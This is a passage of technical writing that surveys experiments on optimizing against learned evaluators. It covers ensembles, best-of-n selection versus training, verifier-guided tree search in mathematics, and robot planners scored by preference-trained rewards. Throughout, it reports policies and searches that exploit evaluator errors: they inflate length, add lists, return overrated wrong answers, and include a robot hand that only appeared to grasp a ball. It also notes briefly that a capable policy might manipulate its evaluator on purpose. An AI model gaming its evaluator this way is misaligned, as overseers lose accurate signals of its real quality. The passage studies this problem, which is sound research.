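If evaluators make different mistakes, a group of them should be harder to exploit than any one. Two research groups tested this both for selection and for training. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold model had 7 billion, and most of their evaluators had 44 million. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people.

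The experiment used five evaluators that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. It combined their scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the evaluators disagreed.

In best-of-n selection, using the evaluators' lowest score or penalizing their disagreement prevented any fall in the gold score, even with 12,500 drafts. Using their plain average still allowed a fall when labels were noisy, because one evaluator's large overestimate can raise the average. In training, the two cautious methods reduced the fall but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single evaluator and noisy labels, stopping the fall took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

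The same cautious ensembles were therefore enough for a selector but not for a training run. This may be partly because training optimised more strongly. Best-of-12,500 is a large search in practice, and producing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That computing time limits how large a search anyone is likely to run, whereas a training run can continue for thousands of steps and the resulting policy needs only one draft per request.

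Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five evaluators from each model, so some evaluators shared pretraining and others did not. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant. A larger evaluator, trained on the same comparisons, scored the results.

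The table uses their detailed results to compare the judge's average scores under two designs. A single evaluator either selected the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies, or served as the training objective with various KL penalties.

| Task | Evaluator size (parameters) | Best-of-n | Training, best penalty | Training, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
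| Summaries | 770 million | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

With the two larger evaluators, training scored well above best-of-n selection, even under the weakest penalty. With the smallest evaluator, training with a weak penalty did much worse than selection on both tasks. Training produced both the best and the worst results, as one would expect if it optimises harder. A developer with a poor evaluator and no way to check the penalty would have done better with selection.

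The table probably makes training look better than it is, because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the evaluators. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge the systems with the largest evaluators. Its judgements showed more exploitation in training, with win rates that fell as KL divergence rose.

Best-of-n also exploited the evaluators, but more mildly. For summaries and the largest evaluators, the average score that an evaluator gave its own choice rose from 0.67 with one draft to 2.88 with 64. Evaluators with different pretraining scored the same choices at 2.35, which supports 76 per cent of the rise. That share was the same at every smaller number of drafts tested. The optimiser's curse produces a constant share when errors are normal, so there is no sign of an approaching collapse. The other 24 per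 cent is probably a low estimate of exploitation, since all the evaluators were trained on the same comparisons and may share mistakes. Evaluators with the same pretraining as the one that made the choice gave a score of 2.63, which reveals less than half as much inflation as the 2.35 does.

Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed these differences. Evaluators of the same size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two large evaluators with different pretraining agreed on the best of 16 summaries only 40 per cent of the time.

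Ensembles of evaluators with varied pretraining helped both for selection and for training. The summary an ensemble chose from 64 candidates beat the base policy's summary 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a single evaluator's choice. But ensembles couldn't correct a mistake that every member made. In training, the share of assistant replies containing a list rose to about half, although only about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected replies in the human data contained one. Summaries doubled in length. When the researchers trained a policy for factual accuracy instead, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

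Eisenstein and colleagues measured these habits only in trained policies, so their results don't show that a selector would avoid them. For example, if the base policy wrote a list 8 per cent of the time and the evaluator always preferred lists, best-of-32 would return a list 93 per cent of the time.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues penalise answers that are unfamiliar, rather than answers on which the members of an ensemble disagree. They train a small network on typical answers from the base policy to predict the evaluator's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the evaluator's score.

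They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems but also tested it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and on the BIG-Bench reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy with 512 drafts.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Evaluator with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
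| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three sets, but on the two harder ones, selection worked best without the evaluator's scores, by taking the most familiar answer. The scores made selection worse on those sets, and the penalty only partly offset this.

Two examples suggest how the method works. The evaluator ranked a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th to first. Only the correct solution gave its answer in the format that the prompt asked for, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the right format. That would help less with tasks that have no set answer format, such as writing a condolence letter. Yu and colleagues did not test a trained policy, so it is also unclear whether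 the penalty would still work as part of a training objective, since a policy could learn to write answers that look familiar and still exploit the evaluator.

### Updating the evaluator during training

In training, developers can collect new judgements as the policy changes and retrain the evaluator on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of this. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh evaluator for each, one stage adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold score. All k stages together add d(α − β log d) + βd log k, where the last term is the gain from updating the evaluator. The estimate assumes that every new evaluator is as good on the current policy's answers as the first was on the base policy's, and that the distances covered in each stage add up to d.

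*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested such updates on two tasks that have no automatic check. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and supplied the true score. In each task, the evaluator was a copy of the model being trained, given grading instructions.

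Training against a fixed evaluator raised the expert's score at first, then lowered it within a few hundred steps. Even at its best checkpoint, the story writer achieved only 8 per cent of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, while the plan writer achieved 39 per cent.

When Ye and Benton regularly retrained the evaluator on the expert's full written assessments, the story writer achieved about 80 per cent of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, and all of it with more judgements. An evaluator trained only on the expert's numerical scores matched the expert better after each update, but the story writer was exploiting it again within 200 steps. Evaluators updated by rewriting their instructions improved little after the first update, contrary to the assumption in Gao and colleagues' estimate.

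The study did not include best-of-n, so it can't show how long selection with the same evaluators would have kept working. It does show that a fixed evaluator is a much weaker objective than one that developers keep correcting. Most comparisons between selection and training use a fixed evaluator, so they test training without ongoing correction, one of its main safeguards.

### What a gold model can't reveal

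A gold model makes these experiments affordable by replacing human judgement with another learned model. The replacement matters in an example from Gao and colleagues, where the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the selector returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 drafts, it returned an answer about potholes in roads, which scored 0.55. The pothole answer counts as an improvement in the experiment, although most people would prefer the sponge.

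Errors that the gold model shares with the people who trained it are harder to notice. If those people often chose confident explanations over working programs, the gold model will have learned the same preference. A policy that becomes more confident without becoming more accurate then raises both the proxy score and the gold score, so the measured exploitation is zero. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. A gold model trained on the same people's judgements would probably have given this behaviour a high score.

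This blind spot could also distort the comparison between selection and training. Training usually moves further from the base policy than selection does, so it has more opportunity to exploit errors that the evaluator and the gold model share. Evaluations with PaLM 2 showed extra exploitation in trained policies, which is consistent with this, though PaLM 2 is also a model with its own errors.

These experiments also cannot show what happens when a policy deliberately manipulates its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones. Even best-of-16 could offer much less protection against the deliberate planners in Turner's argument than the measured curves suggest.

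## Reasoning experiments in which an evaluator prunes a tree of partial solutions

In the language-model experiments described so far, the evaluator judged only finished answers, but a pruner must also judge unfinished ones. Researchers have mostly studied pruning on mathematics problems, where solutions divide naturally into steps and the known answer provides a true score without a gold model.

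### Scoring half a solution

An outcome value model learns from finished solutions alone. Developers have a language model write many solutions to each training problem, mark each one 1 or 0 according to its final answer, and train the evaluator to predict that mark from every point in the text. Suppose a share p of the solutions with a certain opening turn out right. If the evaluator predicts v for that opening, its average squared error is:

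p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v²

This is smallest when v = p, so the evaluator learns the chance that the base policy will finish correctly from that point, even though nobody marked any of the steps.

A process reward model is meant to judge the individual steps of a solution. In the PRM800K dataset, people marked the steps of solutions written by GPT-4. The Math-Shepherd dataset uses cheaper automatic labels, based on whether a model reaches the right answer when it continues from each step. These labels measure a partial solution's chance of success more than the correctness of its latest step, so evaluators trained on them resemble value models.

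A search can exploit a judge of step correctness by restating the problem, which is a correct step that makes no progress. Even a perfect judge of step correctness would give each restatement full marks, whereas a perfect value model would not raise the partial solution's score.

### Directing the search

Beam search can use either kind of score. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) describe a version in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* that extends each of b partial solutions in several ways at each step, usually eight, and keeps the b results with the highest scores.

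Monte Carlo tree search keeps the discarded branches in memory. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search*, describe a system that repeats four operations:

1. Starting from the problem, move down the tree to an unfinished partial solution, choosing at each fork the branch with the highest V + c√(log N / (1 + n)). V is the branch's current value, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the fork, and c is a constant.
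2. Have the policy write several possible next steps.
3. Complete the solution from each new step a few times, score the completed solutions with the evaluator, and use the average as the step's value.
4. Update the average value and visit count of every earlier step on the path.

The square-root term favours branches with few visits. Suppose a search has visited a fork ten times, going eight times to a branch with a value of 0.7 and twice to one with a value of 0.5. With c = 1, the first branch scores 1.21 and the second 1.38, so the search returns to the second. Return visits protect a good branch that the evaluator underrated at first, but they do little about a branch that it consistently overrates, because every V comes from the same evaluator.

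When both the policy and the evaluator started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tree search solved 70.8 per cent of problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, compared with 69.0 per cent for best-of-100. On olympiad problems, tree search solved 34.3 per cent and best-of-100 solved 30.3 per cent. The tree search also used a calculator and gave extra credit to answers that recurred among its completed solutions, so the tree itself may account for little of the gain.

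By contrast, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports that tree search guided by a process reward model did not beat best-of-n on 23 mathematical reasoning problems, although it used more computation. The researchers attribute this to the scores for intermediate steps, which estimated a partial solution's prospects poorly and became less reliable as solutions got longer. Jiang and colleagues' system largely avoids this problem because its evaluator scores only completed solutions, but it has to generate many more solutions.

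### Early signs of exploitation

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) first reported the decline in accuracy at large search sizes. The paper introduced the GSM8K problems and trained a 6-billion-parameter evaluator to pick the best of many complete solutions. Accuracy rose until the evaluator was ranking about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. The paper suggested that larger searches were finding incorrect solutions that the evaluator rated highly.

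"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" reports better results when several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. With 100 solutions, it was best to let only the top 3 to 5 vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30. A large generator with a small evaluator also did much better than the reverse, and the paper suggests that the evaluator may often rely on fairly coarse features of a solution.

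In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-n with beam search on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2. They first trained a process reward model on the human step labels in PRM800K, but even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected that the PRM800K solutions, which came from GPT-4, differed too much from PaLM 2's, so they trained a new evaluator on labels from PaLM 2's own continuations. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes training an evaluator on one model's solutions and using it on another's as a common cause of inaccurate scores.

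With budgets of a few solutions per problem, beam search clearly beat best-of-n on average. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often did worse than best-of-n. The results also depended on problem difficulty, which was divided into five levels by how often the base policy solved each problem. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget increased, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better on the next two levels, and neither method made much progress on the hardest.

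Their explanation is that the evaluator is mostly right on easy problems, so optimising more strongly against it mainly amplifies the misleading features it has learned. On harder problems, the base policy rarely writes a correct solution on its own, so the evaluator's guidance helps more. They nearly matched best-of-64 with a budget of 16 generations by choosing the method according to difficulty.

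Some of the solutions that Snell and colleagues' search produced ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, while others consisted of only one or two steps. Liu and colleagues reported the same two patterns in their survey, in policies trained against evaluators for mathematics. The search led to similar distortions even though it never changed the base policy's weights.

Their third method, lookahead search, scores a step by first writing up to three further steps and judging the result. It generally did worst, which the researchers partly took as evidence that a stronger optimiser exploits the evaluator more. Looking three steps ahead uses the budget four times as fast, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 beams, and this smaller search may explain much of the method's worse results.

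### Guided search falls behind unguided sampling

Yu and colleagues tested pruning more directly by comparing beam search with repeated sampling, in which the base policy writes complete solutions and no evaluator intervenes. They measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any returned solution is correct. This is equivalent to choosing the final answer with a perfect separate test, so an overrated answer cannot be chosen over a correct one. Any loss against repeated sampling therefore comes from what the search explored and pruned.

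The experiments used two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and outcome value models and process reward models were trained for each. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead of repeated sampling when each method returned one solution. It was behind when each returned 16, and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with an outcome value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

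The table shows by how many percentage points guided search beat repeated sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath. For the last two rows, the training data excluded problems of the level shown.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 | 18.9 | −24.4 |
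| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favored guided search. Guided search generated eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, so it could produce about eight times as much text as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions. With equal compute, repeated sampling would have caught up sooner. The process reward models may have done worse partly because the Math-Shepherd data were noisy and lacked some labels.

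Yu and colleagues examined why searches failed when an outcome value model chose which 8 of 64 candidates to keep at each step. They sampled 4 completions of every partial solution on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called a partial solution valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches, the language model had written valid partial solutions at some step, but the search had kept none of them. In the remaining failures, the language model had not written a valid one to keep.

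The experiments also tested pools of up to 256 first steps. As the pool grew, it contained a valid step for more problems, but the evaluator's success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. The evaluator failed most often when valid candidates were rare, as the earlier calculation for stepwise selection predicts.

Repeated sampling also has an advantage that doesn't depend on the evaluator's accuracy. After several rounds of pruning, all 32 survivors may descend from the same opening and share any mistake in it. Thirty-two independent solutions are more varied, so a perfect test is more likely to find a correct one among them.

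This result seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, who found that beam search helped most on fairly hard problems. However, the two studies measured success differently. In Snell and colleagues' study, the system had to choose one final answer, so a correct solution that appeared once among 256 helped little unless the evaluator recognised it. A perfect test would always identify that solution. Pruning therefore helps more when a system lacks a reliable test, but the evaluator's mistakes then also determine the final answer.

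### Overrated wrong answers and discarded right ones

A guided search can return a wrong answer because the evaluator misranks finished solutions or because it prunes the start of a correct one. In the first case, a correct solution might score 0.8 and lose to a wrong one that scores 0.9. In the second, the correct solution might score only 0.3 at its second step, so the search drops it and keeps partial solutions that score 0.5. Both errors lower final accuracy by the same amount, but a perfect checker at the end would fix only the first, because after pruning the correct solution is no longer among the candidates.

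Only overrating a wrong answer is clearly exploitation. In practice, this error often mixes with underrating a correct partial solution, because pruning depends on rank. A correct partial solution can be pruned because its own score is too low or because the scores of several competing partial solutions are too high.

The latest experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues help to separate the two. They ran beam search with a process reward model that scored each step's correctness, then chose the final answer either by taking the highest-scoring solution or by a vote among the finished solutions. The base policy was Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, a small mathematics model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

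| Problems | One unguided solution | Beam search, highest score | Beam search, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 33.6 | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| Science questions | 56.0 | 44.8 | 62.1 |
| Common-sense questions | 35.1 | 31.1 | 46.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 44.2 | 38.0 | 56.6 |

On the last three sets, choosing the highest-scored solution did worse than not searching. The vote did much better with the same kind of search, which implies that the pruning had kept many correct answers but the evaluator had scored wrong ones higher. On MATH, which resembled the evaluator's training problems, the choice of method made little difference.

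The pruning itself contributed little on the unfamiliar sets. A vote among 25 unguided solutions was correct on 63.4 per cent of the science questions, 46.6 per cent of the common-sense questions and 56.0 per cent of the logic puzzles. This was about the same as the guided vote, and it required generating a quarter less text.

Part of the trouble was that the evaluator could give high scores to steps that merely restate the problem. When Fadeeva and colleagues ranked partial solutions with a value model instead, average accuracy for the highest-scored solution rose from 46.0 to 58.7 per cent, and the search generated about 38 per cent less text. Multiplying the value model's scores by the step scores gave an accuracy of only 53.6 per cent.

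A controlled comparison by Dalal and colleagues supports the view that the evaluator matters more than the search method. They ran beam search on 5,975 questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and changed only the score, which was either the output of a Math-Shepherd process reward model or perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text was to the model that generated it. With the process reward model, widening the beam from 1 to 4 raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points for the three models. With perplexity, the changes were +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points.

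The declines under perplexity were not much larger than the standard errors, but the logs show how they happened. In one case, the search chose a wrong answer over the right one by 0.009. In 44 per cent of 2,770 selections in high-school biology, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart. Developers can check such margins without knowing the answers. A width of 4 could take a week of computing for one subject, so the experiment didn't reach the width at which the process reward model might also start to fail.

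### Voting, random selection and stronger checks

Weighted voting limits the effect of one overrated solution. Each finished solution adds its score to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the largest total wins. For example, three solutions that give 12 and score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 total 1.3, which beats a single solution that gives 15 and scores 0.9. A wrong answer can still win if many solutions share it. In Fadeeva and colleagues' tests, weighting the votes of 25 unguided solutions raised average accuracy from 56.2 to 59.4 per cent. With five solutions, average accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but accuracy on the logic puzzles fell by 3 points.

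Their own method, which accepts each step with a probability based on its scores and then takes a vote, reached 63.1 per cent accuracy at its best setting, compared with 60.7 per cent for the best beam search. The researchers raised the scores to different powers to vary how strongly they affected acceptance. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent at a power of 1, peaked at a power of 10 and fell to 62.5 per cent at 20, so fairly strong guidance worked better than weak guidance as long as some randomness remained. In smaller tests, they increased both the number of solutions and the number of candidates per step from 1 to 8. The accuracy of beam search with step scores began to decline at about 3 on the science questions and 5 on the olympiad problems, while the new method stayed among the best at nearly every size.

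To lose fewer valid solutions, Yu and colleagues randomly sampled 8 of 64 candidates, favouring those with higher scores, instead of keeping the 8 highest-scored. This increased the chance of keeping at least one valid candidate by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K, up to 6 on MATH and up to 12 on difficulty levels missing from training.

At the gentlest setting, the evaluator's scores had little effect on which candidates survived. Each candidate's chance was multiplied by e^(score/10), so with scores between 0 and 1 the best candidate was only about 11 per cent more likely to survive than the worst. On MATH, this setting kept a valid candidate more often than stricter settings did. However, keeping varied candidates improves this measure, and a search that prunes almost at random at every step is close to repeated sampling. Yu and colleagues did not report how the setting affected the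 whole search.

In another test, each partial solution was completed once and ranked only by the evaluator's score for the completed version. This improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points. The same evaluator was therefore more useful on finished text, even though a single completion is weak evidence of how other completions would turn out.

More thorough checking can also reduce the evaluator's mistakes. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, 2025) had Google's 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution many times. The system chose the solution with the highest average score, comparing the top solutions in pairs when their scores were close. It solved 8 of 15 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, while taking the most common answer solved 4 and a single attempt solved 1. On a set of 140 reasoning problems,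 it solved 97, compared with 75 for the most common answer.

In one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so no vote would have found it. The correct solution passed 98 per cent of its checks, while the solutions answering 1 scored no more than 36 per cent.

Unlike Cobbe and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that checks were more successful with a larger pool, even on questions where the pool already contained a correct answer. They suggest that with more attempts, at least one correct solution is more likely to be clearly written and so easier to verify. Repeated checking also helps, because averaging 50 independent checks cuts random error to about a seventh. In Dalal and colleagues' formula, if the correct candidate's lead equals the error of one check, 50 checks raise the limit on the pool from 2 or 3 candidates to about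 72 billion. That figure assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, and averaging does not remove a mistake that the model makes every time. The benchmark results also come from single runs, and 15 competition problems are a very small sample.

### One evaluator used for both search and training

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) used a learned evaluator both to select solutions and to train a policy, although their search only reranks finished solutions rather than pruning partial ones.

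The researchers used worked examples to train the evaluator to recognise good reasoning. The positive examples were expert solutions and policy solutions that reached the same answers. The negative examples were policy solutions that reached different answers and expert solutions with inserted errors. They alternated between improving the evaluator and training the policy to score higher on it. People wrote the expert solutions for GSM8K, and language models wrote those for the medical and general academic questions.

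When choosing among 16 solutions, the evaluator beat a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of model, task and type of score. The largest gain was 17.4 points and the only loss was 1.0. Several gains were below one point, with a margin of error of nearly three, so the improvement is less certain than the count suggests. There is better evidence from a test on solutions by a model that had only imitated experts, in which evaluators trained with two other models improved selection in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. In tests with 2 to 16 solutions, the evaluator's top choice did best with few solutions. Voting improved with more solutions, and votes weighted by score did best overall.

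The evaluator was less dependable as an objective. A Qwen2.5 model trained against a version that scored every token solved 38.4 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 70.1 per cent after simple imitation of the experts. A model trained against a version that scored only the end of each solution solved 85.8 per cent. In some runs on academic questions, the learned reward rose without a lasting rise in accuracy, which is the usual sign of exploitation.

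Yet the token-by-token evaluator raised accuracy from 38.4 to 55.7 per cent when used to choose among 16 solutions from the policy that training on its scores had made worse. Its scores still contained useful information that training had failed to turn into better solutions. DeepSeek's report on process reward models describes a similar contrast between using an evaluator to choose solutions and using it for training.

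This favours selection over training, but selection applied much weaker optimisation. Choosing among 16 solutions adds at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence, while training made many successive updates. The alternating training may also have been unstable for reasons other than exploitation. A selector also has more room to help when the policy does badly.

Success at reranking also does not show that this evaluator could prune a tree. When the researchers planted a single error in a correct solution, the sharpest drop in the evaluator's score came within about seven tokens of the error in 55 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and type of score. That is well above chance, but a pruner relying on those drops would often cut in the wrong place.

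Jiang and colleagues also used one evaluator in both search and training, but in training it only chose which solutions to compare. They checked each solution against the known answer, then trained the policy to prefer the evaluator's highest-scored correct solution over its highest-scored wrong one. An evaluator error could make a pair less useful but could not reward a wrong final answer, so the evaluator remained a guide with a separate test even while it shaped training. After one round, the policy solved 58.3 per cent of MATH problems, compared with 54.4 per cent when the pairs were random.

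### From correctness to human judgement

Most of these evaluators learned from answer keys to predict correctness, not human approval. The effect of ranking many noisy scores and the difficulty with unfamiliar material should both carry over to models of human judgement. Snell and colleagues abandoned a process reward model trained on human labels, which is a small piece of direct evidence, though the problem may have been the change of model rather than the human labels.

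In open-ended writing, overrating a weak branch may be a greater danger than pruning a good one. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so a search that prunes the only branch leading to it will fail. A condolence letter can be good in many ways, and a search that drops one good opening will probably keep another. But an evaluator that overrates a smooth, impersonal style could favour it at every pruning step and again when choosing the final letter.

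The remedies work less well for tasks such as writing letters, which have no common final answer to vote on as solutions to a math problem do. Developers could complete each partial letter several times before pruning, but without an answer key they would have to score the completions with the same evaluator. Repeated checks would average out the evaluator's random errors, but not any bias toward smooth prose that it had learned from the people who judged the training examples.

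## Robot experiments in which a planner searches against a learned evaluator

Simulated robot tasks, unlike open-ended writing, have a true score that the simulator can record, such as how well the robot opened a drawer. An evaluator can learn separately from people's choices between two clips of the robot at work. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens to the true score when a planner searches against such an evaluator.

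### How the planner searches

The planner uses model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used this method to race a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, divides it into three steps. With a learned evaluator supplying the scores, they are:

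1. Start from a plan, meaning a sequence of actions for the next few moments, and make many copies with random noise added to the actions.
2. Simulate each copy and add up the evaluator's scores along the way.
3. Average the copies into one plan, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

The robot carries out only the first action of the averaged plan. It then observes its new position and repeats all three steps.

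Each copy's weight is proportional to e^(score/λ), where λ is the temperature. In soft best-of-n, λ multiplied the score, but here it divides it, so a lower temperature means harder search. At λ = 3, a copy that scores one point higher than another gets 1.4 times the weight. At λ = 0.01, it gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so the top-scored copy gets almost all of it and MPPI becomes best-of-n over plans. At a very high temperature, all copies get almost equal weight, whatever their scores.

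The evaluator is a selector here, because nothing else checks a plan before the robot acts on it. Unlike a selector of finished answers, which chooses once, the planner chooses at every step, starting from wherever its earlier choices led. Hard search over 256 plans can move about 4.5 nats from the unguided proposals at each step, and an episode has 150 or 200 steps, so the planner can drift into situations that the base policy would never reach.

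### The design

Bakshi and Bose's main tasks used two simulated walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and a simulated arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. For each task they trained a base policy by imitation. At every step the planner drew 256 noisy variations on the base policy's plan, each 20 steps long, and tested them in the true simulator, so errors in predicting the physics could not affect the results.

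The evaluators were small networks fitted to pairs of clips with the Bradley–Terry model. The labels came from three sources:

- Crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs for each walking robot. Their choices matched the true ranking on 73 per cent of pairs for the cheetah and 64 per cent for the hopper.
- A simulated teacher with deliberate noise labelled up to 2,000 pairs for each arm task and matched the true ranking on 86 to 88 per cent.
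- The two authors compared clips themselves, without seeing the true scores. On one set of 300 drawer pairs, the author's choices matched the true ranking 97.6 per cent of the time, leaving out the 18 per cent of pairs marked "can't tell".

In one control, the planner used the true reward as a perfect evaluator. Another ran the base policy alone, and a third ran the planner with its scores switched off, so it executed a plain average of the noisy plans.

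### Harder search lowered the true score

The table gives the average true return, which is the total task reward over an episode.

| Method | Cheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Planner without scores | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
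| Gentle search, λ = 3 | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, λ = 0.01 | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, perfect evaluator | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

On the cheetah, gentle search with the crowd-trained evaluator did better than the base policy, but switching to hard search lowered the return from 480 to 262. With the perfect evaluator, the same switch raised the return from 884 to 980. Everything else about the planner was the same, so the learned evaluator's mistakes explain the fall.

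On the drawer task, the evaluator trained on human labels did worst. When the planner searched hard against it, the drawer opened in 0 of 20 runs, whereas the base policy alone opened it in 10 of 10. Adding the other author's labels, which brought the total to 500, did not help. On the plate task, however, hard search returned 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels on the same 300 pairs, so evaluators trained on human labels are not always easier to exploit.

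Exploitation explains only part of the hopper's losses. Even with the perfect evaluator, the return fell from 575 to 396, because the hopper often toppled over later in the episode and planning 20 steps ahead did not reveal this in advance.

Search did no harm on the window task. The planner without scores had a return of 295, and hard search raised it to between 375 and 392 at every number of labels tested. Adding noise to the base policy's plan lowered the return much less there than on the other tasks, and choosing among the noisy plans more than made up for the loss. More labels also helped on the drawer task, where the return with an evaluator trained on 2,000 synthetic labels was 899 under gentle search and 948 under hard search. On the plate task, the return still fell from 977 to 319 with 2,000 labels.

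Within each task, the true return depended mostly on how far the planner's weights moved from equal weights. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the return roughly followed ad − bd², the same form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n with language models. The return peaked at a divergence of about 1.4 nats per step for the cheetah and 1.0 for the hopper, which best-of-n selection reaches with only about 10 and 6 candidates, respectively. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, any search lowered the return.

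The effect persisted when the planner used a learned model of the physics instead of a perfect simulator. Harder search lowered the cheetah's return from 377 to 255, while search against the perfect evaluator reached 688. On held-out drawer pairs, an evaluator that used camera images was as accurate as the one that used the simulator's state, but hard search against the image-based evaluator opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

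A more powerful optimiser made the problem worse. *UBP2* (2026) describes a planner that searches optimistically against a learned reward to collect useful preference labels. Bakshi and Bose tested a planner modelled on it that uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws a batch of plans, keeps the highest-scoring ones and centres the next batch on them. It was the strongest planner with the perfect evaluator, but with the learned one it never completed the plate task and had a return of only 68. Because each batch builds on the highest-scoring plans from the last, this method can reach overrated plans in stages, as training can, without changing a policy's weights.

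### Why 97 per cent accuracy gave no warning

The evaluator trained on the human drawer labels agreed with 97 per cent of held-out human choices, the best result of any evaluator in the study. The test used only a tenth of the 300 pairs, but even a larger one would probably not have shown how well the evaluator would work during planning. The test measured how well it ranked clips that a person could tell apart, whereas the planner had to rank 256 variations on a single plan.

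The 55 pairs marked "can't tell" point to the same explanation. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order and retrained the evaluator, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even though every remaining label was correct. The planner needed the close comparisons that people could not make.

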